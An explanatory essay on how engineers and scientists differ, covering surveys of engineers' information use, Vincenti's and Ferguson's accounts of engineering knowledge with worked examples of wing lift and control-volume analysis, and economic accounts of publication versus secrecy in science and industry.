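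An engineer reads text and produces an object. Suppose an engineer reads a handbook, a supplier's catalogue and some test reports on an alloy, then designs a turbine blade. Anyone can measure the blade, so it carries information, but not in words. A colleague who wants to make it lighter may notice that the root is thicker than the calculations require. The drawings give the thickness but probably don't mention that two earlier blades cracked there. Engineers write such documents as a by-product, to go with the hardware, and people who did not see the hardware develop need someone to explain what the documents leave out. Often that person's employer would prefer that they not share this information.

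Allen agreed with Price that technology does not follow from science in a regular sequence. He thought engineers turn to science only when they need something from it.

Some engineering does not fit the model. A builder can work directly from a civil engineer's drawings and specifications, which took as much care as the calculations behind them. A computer program is both text and product, and another programmer can read it, change it and reuse it in another program. The model also oversimplifies science. Price's scientists needed many telephone calls, so papers are less self-sufficient than Allen supposed. The two communities still differ in whom they write for, since a physicist writes a paper so that strangers can use it, while an engineer makes a drawing so that a particular workshop can produce a particular part.

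Aerospace engineers are a partial exception here as well. For *The Diffusion of Federally Funded Aerospace Research and Development*, Pinelli, Kennedy and Barclay surveyed members of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics in 1989 about their most important project of the previous six months. About 65 percent had used US government technical reports in that project. But NASA writes its reports partly for other organizations to use, which makes them closer to scientific papers than to the by-products Allen described.

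### Asking a colleague

If engineers' documents need explaining, we would expect engineers to rely heavily on other people, especially those in the same firm, who know the history and are free to discuss it. Hedvah Shuchman's 1981 survey of American engineers in fourteen industries supports this. The survey had about 1,300 respondents, judging by the 93 aeronautical engineers who made up seven percent of them. According to Pinelli and colleagues, 93 percent of the engineers used their own store of information to solve technical problems, 87 percent asked a co-worker and 61 percent asked their supervisor. Half searched a library, but only a third asked a colleague outside the organization, and 14 percent asked a librarian.

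These figures fit Allen's findings better than Price's slogan. Allen found that engineers read less than scientists, use libraries less, and favour handbooks, standards, specifications and technical reports when they do read. Price would have been more accurate to say that technologists want answers, and that reading is one of the slower ways to get them. An engineer who needs the safe working temperature of a seal, for example, wants that figure rather than a set of articles about seals.

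Shuchman's respondents worked in many kinds of engineering, but the later aerospace surveys drew on a society whose members lean toward research. Pinelli, Kennedy and White wanted to reach people in design and production, so in August 1991 they telephoned 430 people on a Society of Automotive Engineers mailing list (*Engineering Work and Information Use in Aerospace*, 1992). Fewer than four percent had doctorates, and about 63 percent of those who classified their work were in product or process development. Among those still working in aerospace, 79 percent agreed that co-workers were more important sources of information than anyone or anything outside the organization. More strongly agreed that technical uncertainty increases the need for information from inside the organization (58 percent) than from outside it (42 percent).

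Researchers disagree about why engineers ask co-workers for information. Peter Gerstberger and Allen studied how engineers choose among sources and concluded that ease of access matters most, even more than technical quality. In the telephone survey, however, only 13 percent of the aerospace respondents gave accessibility as their main reason for asking co-workers, while half said that co-workers had the most relevant information. Both results could be right, because people may not notice that they ask whoever is nearest, or may not want to admit it. Another study in Pinelli's review found that engineers said that quality and relevance make a source useful, but often went to the most accessible source even when it proved the least useful. The same review reports similar findings for researchers in general, so the habit does not distinguish engineers very well.

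Allen found that a few people, whom he called gatekeepers, bring outside knowledge into a laboratory. Without them, colleagues who only asked each other questions would soon be going over what they already knew. Gatekeepers read more than their colleagues, including the research journals that most engineers don't read, and they know more people in other organizations. Colleagues bring them questions, and they answer in terms that fit the job. This gives Price's model a faster channel than schooling, since a gatekeeper who reads about a new alloy on Monday can tell a designer about it on Tuesday. The designer may never see the article, so a historian who counted the designer's references would miss it.

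When the library didn't help, Shuchman's engineers typically went to a "key person" who knew where to find things. About half of the engineers in the 1989 aerospace survey also consulted a key person on their most important project. Some of these key people were presumably gatekeepers, though others may just have been senior. Pinelli and colleagues caution that people can learn from their contacts only what those contacts know, and that there is little evidence on how well go-betweens of any sort transfer knowledge.

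### What engineers and scientists want from their work

Engineers may look inward because of how their careers advance. R. Richard Ritti studied engineers in industry and found that their goals closely matched those of their companies. According to Pinelli's account of his conclusions, they wanted to meet schedules, develop products that would sell and help the company expand. Engineers and scientists both wanted to advance, but engineers advanced through work inside the organization, while scientists relied on a reputation outside it. Scientists with doctorates clearly valued publishing their results and choosing their own work, which engineers with bachelor's degrees valued least of all.

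This is the most direct support for the part of Price's slogan about writing. It also agrees with historians' finding that American engineers measured success by their position in the company. Firms have their own reason to keep technical knowledge private, and Holmfeld, who studied people working on rocket engines, described strong norms against sharing it with outsiders.

However, the scientists Ritti studied had doctorates and the engineers did not, so the two groups differed in education as well as profession. Someone who has spent five years learning to write a thesis, under professors whose careers depend on publishing, will probably care about publication whether the thesis is in science or engineering. Allen himself called the level of education "perhaps the single most important difference between the two".

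### Engineers and scientists in one survey

The best way to separate the effect of being an engineer from the effects of education and employer is to ask engineers and scientists in similar workplaces the same questions. Pinelli, Kennedy and Barclay came close to this in their main 1989 survey. Of the 2,016 people who answered, 1,627 had trained as engineers and 235 as scientists. They recalled their most important project, task or problem of the past six months and numbered the steps they took to find information. The table shows the share of each group that used each source, calculated from the figures Pinelli and colleagues report.

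| Source | Engineers | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Personal store of information | 74% | 77% |
| Colleague in the organization | 67% | 69% |
| Library search | 58% | 62% |
| Key person in the organization | 52% | 45% |
| Colleague outside the organization | 47% | 45% |
| Database search | 45% | 46% |
| Supervisor | 44% | 35% |
| Librarian in the organization | 31% | 31% |
| Librarian outside the organization | 21% | 21% |

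Scientists and engineers both started with information they already had, then asked a colleague, then a key person, and turned to librarians last. Pinelli and colleagues concluded that the two groups did not differ. With only 235 scientists, the gap in library use could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap in consulting supervisors, which Ritti's account would predict because engineers' prospects depend on the boss. But his account would also predict that scientists were more likely than engineers to ask somebody outside the organization, and they were not.

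The result counts against Pinelli's argument, in a review of the same year, that lumping engineers and scientists together defeats the purpose of such studies. It counts less against Allen, who thought that scientists and engineers have similar needs for information but differ in what they produce from it. The questionnaire's nine items are all sources of information, where he expected the two groups to be similar. To test his model, the surveyors would have had to ask what each project produced and whether a stranger could use it.

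The sample also made a difference harder to find. The scientists were people with science degrees who had joined an aerospace society, and many of them may have been doing engineering. The engineers were also unusual. Over 31 percent of respondents in these surveys had doctorates, another 39 percent had master's degrees, and only 28 percent gave design or development as their main activity. Most were managers, researchers or academics. A survey of bench chemists in universities and production engineers in car factories might well have found a difference, but it would have been hard to tell whether the profession or the workplace caused it. A 1966 study by the System Development Corporation had found that people's use of technical information varied with the kind of organization, the stage of the project and years of experience, as well as with whether they were engineers or scientists.

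A comparison among engineers supports the same conclusion. In 1988, Pinelli's team used Shuchman's list of sources in a pilot survey of the same aerospace society, and 606 of about 2,000 people replied. The respondents were much more likely than Shuchman's engineers to search a library (68 percent against 50) and to ask an outside colleague (56 percent against 33), and less likely to ask a supervisor (50 percent against 61). In all three respects, these research-minded engineers look more like Allen's and Ritti's scientists than Shuchman's engineers do. Pinelli's team judged that the pattern matched Shuchman's and that only the amount of use was greater, which seems to understate the contrast. The even larger gap in database searches (53 percent against 20) may be due more to the spread of computers in the seven years between the surveys. The low response rate is another reason for caution,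 since people who like technical literature may be more willing to fill in a form about it.

These surveys are all old and American. They date from a time when using the literature usually meant walking to a library, and other studies of the period found that people used a source more when it was nearby. The percentages for libraries and librarians are therefore a poor guide to engineers who can search from their desks. Surveys in other countries might also have produced different results. In France, for example, Navier had good reason to publish, because a theoretical work could help an engineer get into the Academy of Sciences.

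Doctoral training cannot fully explain Ritti's contrast, since some of the contrast appears among undergraduates. Gilbert Krulee and Eugene Nadler found that science students valued independence and learning for its own sake more, while engineering students cared more about success and professional preparation. Many engineering students expected more satisfaction from their families than from their careers, and science students more often expected the reverse. So people with different aims seem to choose different fields, and some of those aims then lead to a doctorate.

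Having its own training is part of what makes a group a community, so education is not merely a factor to control for when looking for the communities. It also affects where the boundary between them falls. If a research degree makes people write for strangers, then a professor of mechanical engineering who publishes on how metals crack belongs, as a communicator, with the physicists, and a chemist who runs a production line belongs with the engineers. Price's definition, which counts anyone who has published a paper as a scientist, already places the professor with the scientists.

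## What engineers know that scientists do not

A professor of mechanical engineering may publish like a physicist and still know how to do things that a physicist does not. So what divides the two communities might be what their members know, rather than how they communicate. Bunge accepted that engineers have some theories of their own. Layton and several later writers went further and argued that engineers have a distinct kind of knowledge.

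Philosophers were slow to take an interest in what engineers know. *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology* gives two explanations that Rachel Laudan offered in 1984. One is the popularity of the applied-science view, which leaves engineers with little knowledge of their own. The other is that part of what engineers know is tacit, meaning that they can use it but cannot easily put it into words.

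### Design and the mind's eye

Layton's 1974 article, *Technology as Knowledge*, put design at the centre of what engineers do. According to the Society for the History of Technology, he saw design as fitting technical means to social ends, which requires judging which ends matter. He also wrote that engineers have "a plastic, geometrical, and to some extent non-verbal mode of thought", and that in this they are more like artists than philosophers.

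Eugene Ferguson, a historian and museum curator, developed this remark into a long argument in *The Mind's Eye* (1977). He describes someone designing a diesel engine. Square corners in the combustion chamber would give more volume, while rounded ones would be stronger. The designer must also place the valves and choose the length of the piston. Calculation may settle the thickness of a wall or the diameter of a pin, but the designer decides most of the rest by picturing the engine and judging whether it looks right. No scientist could have told the first motorcycle builders where to put the battery and the fuel tank, either.

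Ferguson's best evidence comes from old books of machines. Around 1475 the Italian engineer Francesco di Giorgio drew a two-cylinder water pump worked by one man, and Ferguson found the same pump, slightly modified, in books of 1607, 1739 and 1943. Agostino Ramelli opened his machine book of 1588 with eight large pages arguing that all the mechanical arts rest on mathematics, but Ferguson found no mathematics in the designs that followed. So engineers passed on knowledge in pictures for centuries, and at least one gave a misleading account of where his knowledge came from.

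The evidence about how people think is weaker. Ferguson cites Francis Galton, who questioned scientists in 1880 and learned that most of them thought in words, with hardly any images. Galton believed that inventors could picture their machines in three dimensions as they walked about. But Ferguson also mentions that Albert Einstein rarely thought in words, and that Lord Kelvin's test of understanding in physics was whether one could make a mechanical model. Some physicists evidently think in pictures too. The difference may only be that an engineer's work has to end in something whose shape somebody must choose.

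Ferguson feared that American engineering schools were losing this ability by replacing mechanical drawing with numerical analysis. He blamed the new training for blunders such as a fast train that could not run in a snowstorm because a fan sucked snow into its electrical system. That example is weak evidence, since engineers who could draw well also made mistakes. The National Park Service's experience is better evidence, because when it wanted students to draw historic machinery, it could find capable ones only in schools of architecture. If visual knowledge is what separates engineers from scientists, then schools can remove much of the separation by changing their courses.

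### Six kinds of knowledge in one aeroplane

Walter Vincenti gave a fuller inventory of engineering knowledge in his 1990 book, *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, which uses five case studies from American aviation. He had spent seventeen years doing aeronautical research for the US government and taught aerodynamics at Stanford before he turned to history. The book deals mostly with normal design, in which engineers already know how that kind of device works and roughly what it should look like, rather than radical design, in which they don't.

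Vincenti sorted design knowledge into six categories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists. An invented example can illustrate all six. Suppose a team has to design a light aeroplane that weighs 1,000 kilograms when loaded and can use short grass airfields.

A design team starts with what Vincenti called fundamental design concepts. One is the operational principle, or how a device works. An aeroplane's wings hold it up as long as it moves forward, and an engine overcomes the drag. Another is the normal configuration, the arrangement everyone takes for granted, such as a propeller in front, one pair of wings and a tail behind.

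The next kind of knowledge is criteria and specifications. Somebody has to translate "short grass airfields" into a number an engineer can calculate with, for example that the aeroplane must still fly at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour). This can take years. In one of Vincenti's cases, engineers and test pilots gradually turned pilots' opinions about how an aeroplane should handle into requirements a designer could meet.

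The team also needs theoretical tools, such as the formula for lift, ½ρV²SC, where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, S the area of the wing and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. It needs quantitative data to put into the formula. The density of air near the ground is about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, and wind-tunnel tests might show that C cannot exceed 1.6 for this wing. At the slowest speed, the lift must equal the weight, about 9,800 newtons. Solving for S gives a wing of about 16 square metres.

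Practical considerations are things that people learn on the job and may never write down. For example, dents and dead insects roughen a wing, so it may not lift as well as the clean model in the wind tunnel. Someone also has to be able to get a hand inside the wing to fasten the skin. When Vincenti studied the flush rivets that give an aircraft a smooth surface, he found that mechanics had developed a feel for how hard to press, which no drawing specified.

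Finally, there are design instrumentalities, the procedures and habits of judgement that a team uses to get from one decision to the next. In *What Engineers Know* (2001), the philosopher Joseph Pitt quotes Vincenti's main example, in which the design of an aeroplane has five levels: defining the project, laying out the whole aircraft, dividing it into major components such as the wing, dividing each component by engineering discipline, and solving specific problems such as the wing's cross-section. Designers move up and down these levels many times. In the example, a wing of 16 square metres may turn out heavier than assumed, so the aeroplane needs more lift, which requires a larger and still heavier wing. The designers repeat the calculation until the numbers stop changing. Larry Bucciarelli, who also studied engineers at work, denied that there is any single design process, but Pitt thinks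 he described much the same back-and-forth with more people involved.

### Which of the six tell engineers what to do

Theoretical tools and quantitative data overlap most with science. The Stanford Encyclopedia matches them to Bunge's substantive theories, which describe the object being acted on. A physicist could have supplied the lift formula, and certainly the density of air.

Engineers have often had to produce this knowledge themselves. In *What Engineers Know*, a 1997 interview in Invention & Technology, Vincenti recalls that his first historical study was of William Durand and Everett Lesley, who tested propellers at Stanford from 1916 to 1926. They varied the shape systematically and measured the results, because no theory could predict a propeller's performance well enough to design one. Vincenti's *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (2001)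 describes how his own group measured 19 related wings in a supersonic wind tunnel between 1946 and 1948 and also analysed them theoretically. A theorist might do this to find out whether the theory is true, but a designer wants to know how large an error to expect from it on the next wing.

Vincenti regarded the other four categories as prescriptive, meaning that they concern what to do rather than how things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia questions this, pointing out that an operational principle is a description. Wings hold up a moving aeroplane whether or not anybody wants to fly. The principle becomes advice only when it is used in an argument addressed to someone with that goal. Conversely, a girder's safety factor is an instruction to be careful, although it looks like quantitative data because it is a number in a table.

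The philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed that prescriptive knowledge has its own form, roughly "if you want A and your situation is B, you ought to do X". But only the goal depends on what people want, as with the limit on the balcony's sag. For the aeroplane, the goal is 25 metres per second, and a physicist could check that it needs 16 square metres of wing to meet it. Most of Vincenti's categories therefore seem to mix description and prescription.

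The inventory still shows how much a good physicist would have to learn before designing a safe aeroplane. But a physicist could probably acquire nearly all of that knowledge with a few years' practice, and Vincenti also wanted to show that engineers think differently.

### Drawing a box around the problem

His best example of this is control-volume analysis. *Why the Balance Principle Should Replace the Reynolds Transport Theorem* (Gray, 2008) defines a control volume as any region of space that someone mentally separates from the rest of the universe to solve a problem. The engineer draws an imaginary boundary around the water in a pump, for example, or around a whole jet engine. Fluid can flow through the boundary, and the engineer balances what enters against what leaves, much as an accountant does with money.

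Suppose that a horizontal jet of water hits a flat plate head-on. It delivers 10 kilograms of water a second at 20 metres a second, and all of the water then runs off sideways along the plate. Near the plate the water slows, spreads and perhaps swirls, and its pressure varies from point to point. To find the force, the engineer draws a box around this water and balances its momentum, which is mass times velocity:

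force on the water = momentum building up inside per second + momentum leaving per second − momentum entering per second

In a steady flow nothing builds up inside, so the balance reduces to F = ṁ(v_out − v_in), where ṁ is the mass passing through each second and v_in and v_out are velocities along the line of the jet. The water comes in at 20 metres per second and leaves with no velocity in that direction, so F is 10 × (0 − 20), or −200 newtons. The minus sign means the plate pushes the water backwards. The water pushes the plate forwards with an equal force, about the weight of a 20-kilogram sack.

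The calculation doesn't include the complicated flow inside the box, so *Control Volume (Integral) Technique*, a set of Penn State course notes, compares the region to a black box. The method also lets a designer compare shapes quickly. If a curved plate turned the water straight back at the same speed, the force on it would be 400 newtons, which is why one common type of water turbine has cup-shaped buckets.

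In return, the engineer gives up a lot of detail. The total of 200 newtons doesn't show where the pressure is greatest, so the engineer can't use it to predict whether a thin plate will dent in the middle. The engineer also had to know beforehand that the water runs off sideways. Ain Sonin, who taught mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), advises students to draw the boundary through places where they know the flow or can work it out. In *Fundamental Laws of Motion for Particles, Material Volumes, and Control Volumes* (2003), he warns that such balances don't show how the velocity varies across a stream.

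Gray summarizes Vincenti's history of the method. Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician and physicist, used it in 1738 to analyse a jet hitting a plate. Until 1913 people used the idea only occasionally, for instance on turbines and ships' propellers. That year the German engineer Ludwig Prandtl applied it systematically to a collection of problems, and professors at MIT made it general after 1945. Physics textbooks of the time left it out. Vincenti explained the difference by what each group needs. "Engineers, unlike physicists, are after useful artifacts," he wrote, in a passage that opens Engineering LibreTexts' *Preface* to an engineering course, and they have to predict how those artefacts will perform. A turbine designer needs to know the force, but can often manage without an explanation of the swirling.

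### New knowledge or the same knowledge rearranged

Control-volume analysis contains no new law of nature. We can derive the result from Newton's second law, which applies to a fixed body of matter, by following the same water for a hundredth of a second. In that time 0.1 kilograms enters the box and 0.1 kilograms leaves it sideways, while the flow in between keeps the same pattern. The water we are following loses 0.1 × 20, or 2 units, of forward momentum. Losing that much in a hundredth of a second takes a force of 200 newtons, as before. Sonin's notes give the general proof for any boundary, even one that moves and changes shape.

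Counting only facts about nature as knowledge is too strict. By that standard, engineers might know nothing here that physicists don't, but mathematicians would also learn nothing by proving a theorem, since the theorem already follows from the axioms.

Sonin explains that to use the laws in their original form, engineers have to follow a body of fluid whose edges move and stretch with the flow, and they cannot know where the edges will be until they have solved the problem. The rearranged laws remove this difficulty by letting engineers choose the boundary themselves. The method therefore gives people an ability that Newton's laws alone do not, and it seems reasonable to count it as knowledge of how to do something.

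It is harder to show that this ability reflects a special way of thinking, because physics students learn something very similar when they study electricity. To use Gauss's law, they draw an imaginary closed surface around some charges and relate the total field passing through it to the charge inside. They, too, can ignore how the charges inside are arranged. A physicist comfortable with this could probably learn the momentum balance in an afternoon.

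The method's absence from physics courses also does not show that physicists think differently, because students who never study flowing fluids have no need for a method of analysing them. In December 2003, *Continuum Mechanics in Physics Education*, published in Physics Today, noted that the most popular textbooks for classical mechanics courses generally omit fluids and solids. It gave several reasons, including crowded curricula and physicists who do not feel prepared to teach the subject. *Fluid Mechanics in the Physics Curriculum* quotes the chemical engineer Byron Bird, who regarded his own 1968 course as a third semester of physics because elementary physics had almost nothing on the flow of fluids or heat.

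The two groups still differ in what they know. Neumann (2004), in *Physics Curriculum Needs Fluid Mechanics*, writes that since moving from physics to the engineering of microscopic machines, he has wondered why everyone he meets who can do fluid mechanics trained as a mechanical engineer. This is one man's experience, but required courses would produce this kind of difference.

Engineers disagree about how to arrange this knowledge. Since the 1960s most American engineering textbooks have started with the laws for a fixed body of matter and derived the laws for a control volume from them by a rather long proof. Gray would skip the proof and start with a balance, in which whatever builds up in a region must have come in from outside or arisen within it. He thinks students find this obvious, and chemical engineers have taught it that way for decades. He connects the longer route with the postwar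 turn to engineering science. A 1960 textbook's author even boasted of developing the fundamentals "with a minimum of attention to practical applications". So American professors taught control-volume analysis, Vincenti's best example of engineers' thinking, in a form that a physicist might have preferred.

The theory of wings may be a better test, because there engineers and physicists disagreed about what to believe. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science describes a study by the sociologist David Bloor of rival theories in the early twentieth century. Mathematical physicists trained at Cambridge dominated British aerodynamics, while the German experts, led by Prandtl, were engineers who were also good mathematicians. The Germans used a theory that treated air as frictionless over most of the flow and attributed lift to its circulation around the wing. The British objected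 that nothing could start the circulation in a truly frictionless fluid. Prandtl's group was willing to use a theory that gave good predictions even though no one had fully explained how the circulation started, much as engineers had measured the strength of iron without waiting for a theory of molecules. But Bloor's physicists were British and his engineers were German, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of profession from that of national training.

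### Pitt's defence of the cookbook

Pitt makes a bolder claim than Vincenti, that what engineers know is more secure than what scientists know. On his account, a claim becomes knowledge when the appropriate community endorses it by agreed standards, and the ultimate test is whether people can act on it successfully.

Pitt thinks science does rather badly by this test. Scientists aim to explain, and their claims get their meaning from theories. When scientists abandon a theory, they lose its explanations too, so he considers the history of science largely one of failure. Engineers have a particular job to do, with a budget and a deadline, and can tell whether they have done it. They record their solutions in handbooks that engineers in other fields and countries can use. He says people who sneer at "cookbook engineering" forget that an engineer has to know which book to look in, and that a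 good cookbook works for anyone.

The Britannia Bridge in Wales supports Pitt's point about knowledge travelling between fields. In the 1840s Robert Stephenson proposed carrying trains across the Menai Strait through two iron tubes with unsupported spans of 450 feet. His colleagues tested model tubes and found that the main danger was buckling in the thin plates on top. As Vincenti told Invention & Technology, they had no theory to start from. Engineers built only a few more bridges of this type, but they used what they had learned about buckling to design cranes, ships' hulls and eventually aeroplanes.

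But bridges designed by accepted methods can still fail. In November 1940, a suspension bridge at Tacoma, Washington, twisted apart in a moderate wind, four months after it opened. Its designers had used accepted methods of calculation, which treated the wind as a steady sideways push. Pitt does say that a handbook works anywhere only if engineers allow for the right contingencies, but the engineers at Tacoma did not discover one of those contingencies until the bridge collapsed.

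Pitt's comparison is also uneven, because he sets engineers' data and procedures against scientists' theories. Scientists have handbooks too. The measured melting point of iron did not change when physicists replaced their theory of the atom, and astronomers could predict eclipses well before Newton. Engineers also abandon theories. Success in use is not a reliable sign of truth, as Bunge's telescope example shows.

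Even if Pitt is right about security, his definition makes it hard to use knowledge to explain why there are two communities. If a claim becomes knowledge only when a community endorses it, the community and its standards must exist first. The momentum balance fits this order. Anyone who knows Newton's laws can check the 200 newtons, and the first person to do such a calculation was not an engineer. Engineering professors made the method standard in their courses because their graduates would design pumps and turbines.

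## Publication, secrecy and pay as the source of the difference

If a community has to exist before it can endorse anything as knowledge, its standards must come from somewhere else. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David traced them to the rules for disclosing results and rewarding researchers. On their view, a chemist who gets credit by publishing is a scientist, but would be a technologist if doing the same experiments for an owner who profits by keeping the results private.

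They outlined this view in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985) and gave the best-known version in *Toward a new economics of science* (1994). Dasgupta restated it with three other economists in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* (Barba Navaretti et al., 1996), which explains why they reject the usual ways of separating science from technology. Scientists may well look for general principles while technologists look for practical devices, but a good theory should explain that difference instead of starting from it. The source of funding does not separate the two either. Taxpayers fund military laboratories, but the economists count these laboratories as part of technology because they keep their findings secret.

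Medieval Indian logicians lived on what pupils and aristocratic patrons paid them, so they guarded their methods, and important systems of logic died with them. Barba Navaretti and colleagues therefore conclude that these logicians "were compelled to be technologists", though few people would use the word that way. We can test the claim that rules about reward cause people to publish or keep quiet, but we can't test this definition of a technologist, just as we can't test Price's definition of a scientist as anyone who has published a paper.

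### Paying for effort that nobody can see

A university can check that its researchers turn up at the laboratory and give their lectures, but not how hard they think. A researcher with no results may have been lazy or unlucky.

Suppose a researcher who works hard has a one in five chance of solving a problem, while one who coasts has a one in twenty chance. Working hard means giving up evenings and weekends that the researcher values at $15,000. A flat salary gives no reason to do so. A prize for success raises the expected reward for hard work by 15 percent of the prize, so the prize must be worth at least $100,000, in money or in something the researcher values as much. But if the prize were the only pay, four in five hard-working researchers would get nothing, and few people without other money to live on would take the job.

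University scientists therefore receive a fixed salary, usually for teaching, and those who discover something also receive promotions, awards and the esteem of colleagues. The economist Kenneth Arrow called it "something of a lucky accident" that teaching and research go together so well.

The prize for a discovery has to go to whoever makes it first, because anyone who comes second could have copied the winner. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*, compares research with mining. A mine owner will pay as much for the second ton of coal as for the first, but a second paper reporting the same discovery is worth much less, although it helps to confirm the first. Researchers can prove they were first only by publishing, so it is in their interest to disclose their results. Publishing earns them credit, the only kind of ownership their community recognizes. They may still hide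 half-finished work in case a rival finishes it.

Other researchers benefit too. They can check a published result for errors, and some will have skills or equipment that the discoverer lacks.

The reward for proprietary research, whose results the owner keeps secret or patents, is profit. Every competitor who learns the result reduces that profit, so the owner wants to keep it secret. Secrecy is risky because someone else may make the same discovery later. A patent is a compromise in which the owner describes the invention publicly in exchange for an exclusive right to use it for a time. Originality also matters less than it does in a university, because a company that finds a profitable use for an old principle keeps the money, and whoever discovered the principle gets none of it.

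### One alloy under two sets of rules

Suppose a metallurgist finds that adding a little of a cheap element to an alloy lets turbine blades run 30 °C hotter. A manufacturer that used the discovery would earn an extra $2 million a year for as long as no competitor knew about it.

At a university, the metallurgist writes a paper giving the alloy's composition, heat treatment and test results, and submits it quickly. Soon every manufacturer uses the alloy, and competition passes most of the gain on to turbine buyers. The metallurgist receives none of the $2 million but may get a promotion. If another laboratory had published the same result two months earlier, the metallurgist would have received almost nothing for the same work.

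At a turbine company, the metallurgist makes the same measurements but writes them up in an internal report and says nothing about the alloy at conferences. If the company keeps the composition secret and a competitor takes three years to work it out, the company earns $6 million. It might earn more with a patent, but competitors would learn that such an alloy is possible and could look for a different element with the same effect. An earlier paper from another laboratory would rule out the patent, but the company could still profit by being the first to sell the blades.

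The inventors of the transistor were subject to both sets of rules. According to Barba Navaretti and colleagues, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first working transistor at Bell Laboratories in late December 1947. Perhaps twenty-five other organizations could have built one if they had known it was possible. The company wanted time to understand the device well enough to patent it, while the inventors wanted to establish their priority with a paper in the *Physical Review*. Bell let them publish only when it suited the company, filing its first patent application in February 1948 and keeping the discovery secret for about seven months, until just before the paper appeared.

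Dasgupta and David thought that society gains from having both systems. Researchers who compete under a single set of rules tend to choose similar projects, so a second set of rules leads to a wider range of attempts. The two systems also depend on each other, since companies use published findings. They conclude by calling for ample public support for open science, the system that gives credit to whoever publishes first, and warn that the arrangement may be more fragile than people suppose. Rowland, Bush and Price had made much the same recommendation for quite different reasons, so it doesn't help much in deciding which of them was right about engineers.

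### Holmfeld's list of norms

John Holmfeld had already compared the reward norms of engineers and scientists when he studied how they communicate. The table is based on Pinelli's summary, which comes from Holmfeld except for one item.

| | Engineers | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a contribution | Technical knowledge that goes into a product, whether or not it is new | New and original knowledge |
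| Main reward | Money or material goods | Recognition from colleagues |
| Seeking rewards from outside the community | Proper, and encouraged | Not proper in return for scientific work |
| What people exchange | Products | Knowledge and recognition |
| Openness | Strong norms against sharing knowledge freely with outsiders | Strong norms against any restriction on communication |

Dasgupta and David would predict most of this. They also explain why the rows go together. People rewarded with recognition need to publish, and people whose employer sells a product need to keep quiet. But Holmfeld was describing what each group considers proper, which is more than a response to incentives. A scientist who thinks it shameful to work for money might still think so at a company.

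Holmfeld's comparison can't show whether profession or employer matters more. His engineers worked on rocket engines, where military and commercial secrecy are both strong, and a chemist in the same building would presumably have faced the same restrictions.

### What scientists will give up to publish

The rules could produce all of this behaviour even if everyone wanted the same things. One way to find out what researchers want is to see how much pay they will give up to publish.

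Comparing salaries at companies that allow publication with salaries at companies that don't can give the wrong answer, because the scientists in the two groups may differ in ability. Suppose one biologist is offered $90,000 by a company that allows publication and $110,000 by one that forbids it, while a less able biologist is offered $60,000 and $75,000. If the first takes the job with publication and the second takes the job without it, a survey of their salaries will show the publishing scientist earning $15,000 more, even though both were offered more to work without publishing.

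Scott Stern avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing the salaries in the job offers each postdoctoral biologist had received before accepting one. Offers that allowed more scientific activity, including publication, came with lower pay. The discount for being allowed to publish was roughly a fifth to a quarter of salary. Stern got a similar result when he left out offers from universities, so low academic pay alone did not explain it. But the discount depended on comparing offers to the same person.

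Stern's result shows that something about these jobs is worth money to biologists, but not what it is. They may care about adding to public knowledge, or they may be following the rules of open science for profit, because papers will help them get a better job later. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, point out that the motive matters to employers, since a scientist who accepts low pay to build a reputation may soon ask for a raise or leave.

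A market discount also shows little about how much individual scientists differ. For *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at companies with different publishing policies but otherwise identical jobs. Their answers varied a great deal, and some seemed to regard publishing as a burden. The jobs were imaginary, so respondents could sound principled without giving up any pay, while Stern's offers were real. But the survey reached people before employers had sorted them into one kind of job or the other.

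In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) extended the work to more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for jobs. Almost no amount of money would persuade some of them to give up publishing, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates wanted more money to stop publishing if they cared more about recognition from their peers or contributing to society, and less if they cared more about money.

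Those who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at top universities, also wanted more. They were expensive to hire even when the job allowed publication. So a secretive company can avoid paying extra by hiring people who don't mind secrecy, but it will probably miss some of the best candidates.

These differences make it hard to argue that scientists share a single set of values. They also count somewhat against a pure version of the rules account, because people who have just finished the same kind of training and face the same job market want quite different things from it.

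### The same degree and a different employer

*A multidimensional view of industrial and academic science* (Sauermann and Stephan, 2011) uses a 2003 national survey to compare 5,018 American researchers in the life and physical sciences. Unlike Ritti's engineers and scientists, these researchers all had doctorates. About 64 percent worked at universities or medical schools and 36 percent at companies.

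| | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Published at least once in five years | 92% | 62% |
| Applied for a patent at least once in five years | 16% | 50% |
| Very satisfied with their independence | 78% | 51% |
| Consider independence very important | 81% | 61% |
| Consider salary very important | 37% | 47% |

The gaps in publishing and patenting are large for people with such similar education. They arise partly because the two groups did different work. About two thirds of the university scientists did mainly basic research, while over 90 percent of the company scientists did applied research or development. But differences remained when Sauermann and Stephan controlled for the type of research. This is some of the best evidence for Dasgupta and David's claim that people doing the same work will treat the results differently under different rules.

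Still, 62 percent of company scientists had published, which is a large share for people expected to keep their work secret. Companies have reasons to allow this. A paper can stop a competitor from patenting the same idea, attract good recruits or make it easier to work with universities. AI companies also have to choose which results to disclose. Publishing varied by field as well, with 71 percent of life scientists in companies having published, compared with 54 percent of physical scientists. "Proprietary" therefore covers a range of policies, and the same company scientist may be free to publish some work but have to keep other work secret.

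Company scientists earned about $25,000 a year more on average. Some economists think that companies have to pay extra to make up for the lack of freedom, but in this survey the scientists who were more satisfied with their independence also tended to earn more. Sauermann and Stephan warn against reading much into this pattern, because able people can get both higher pay and more independence. Stern's comparison of offers was designed to solve this problem. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) puts the pay gap between universities and industry at 28 percent, falling to 13 percent after adjusting for personal characteristics and for who chooses which career. More than half of the gap therefore seems to come from differences between the people rather than between the jobs.

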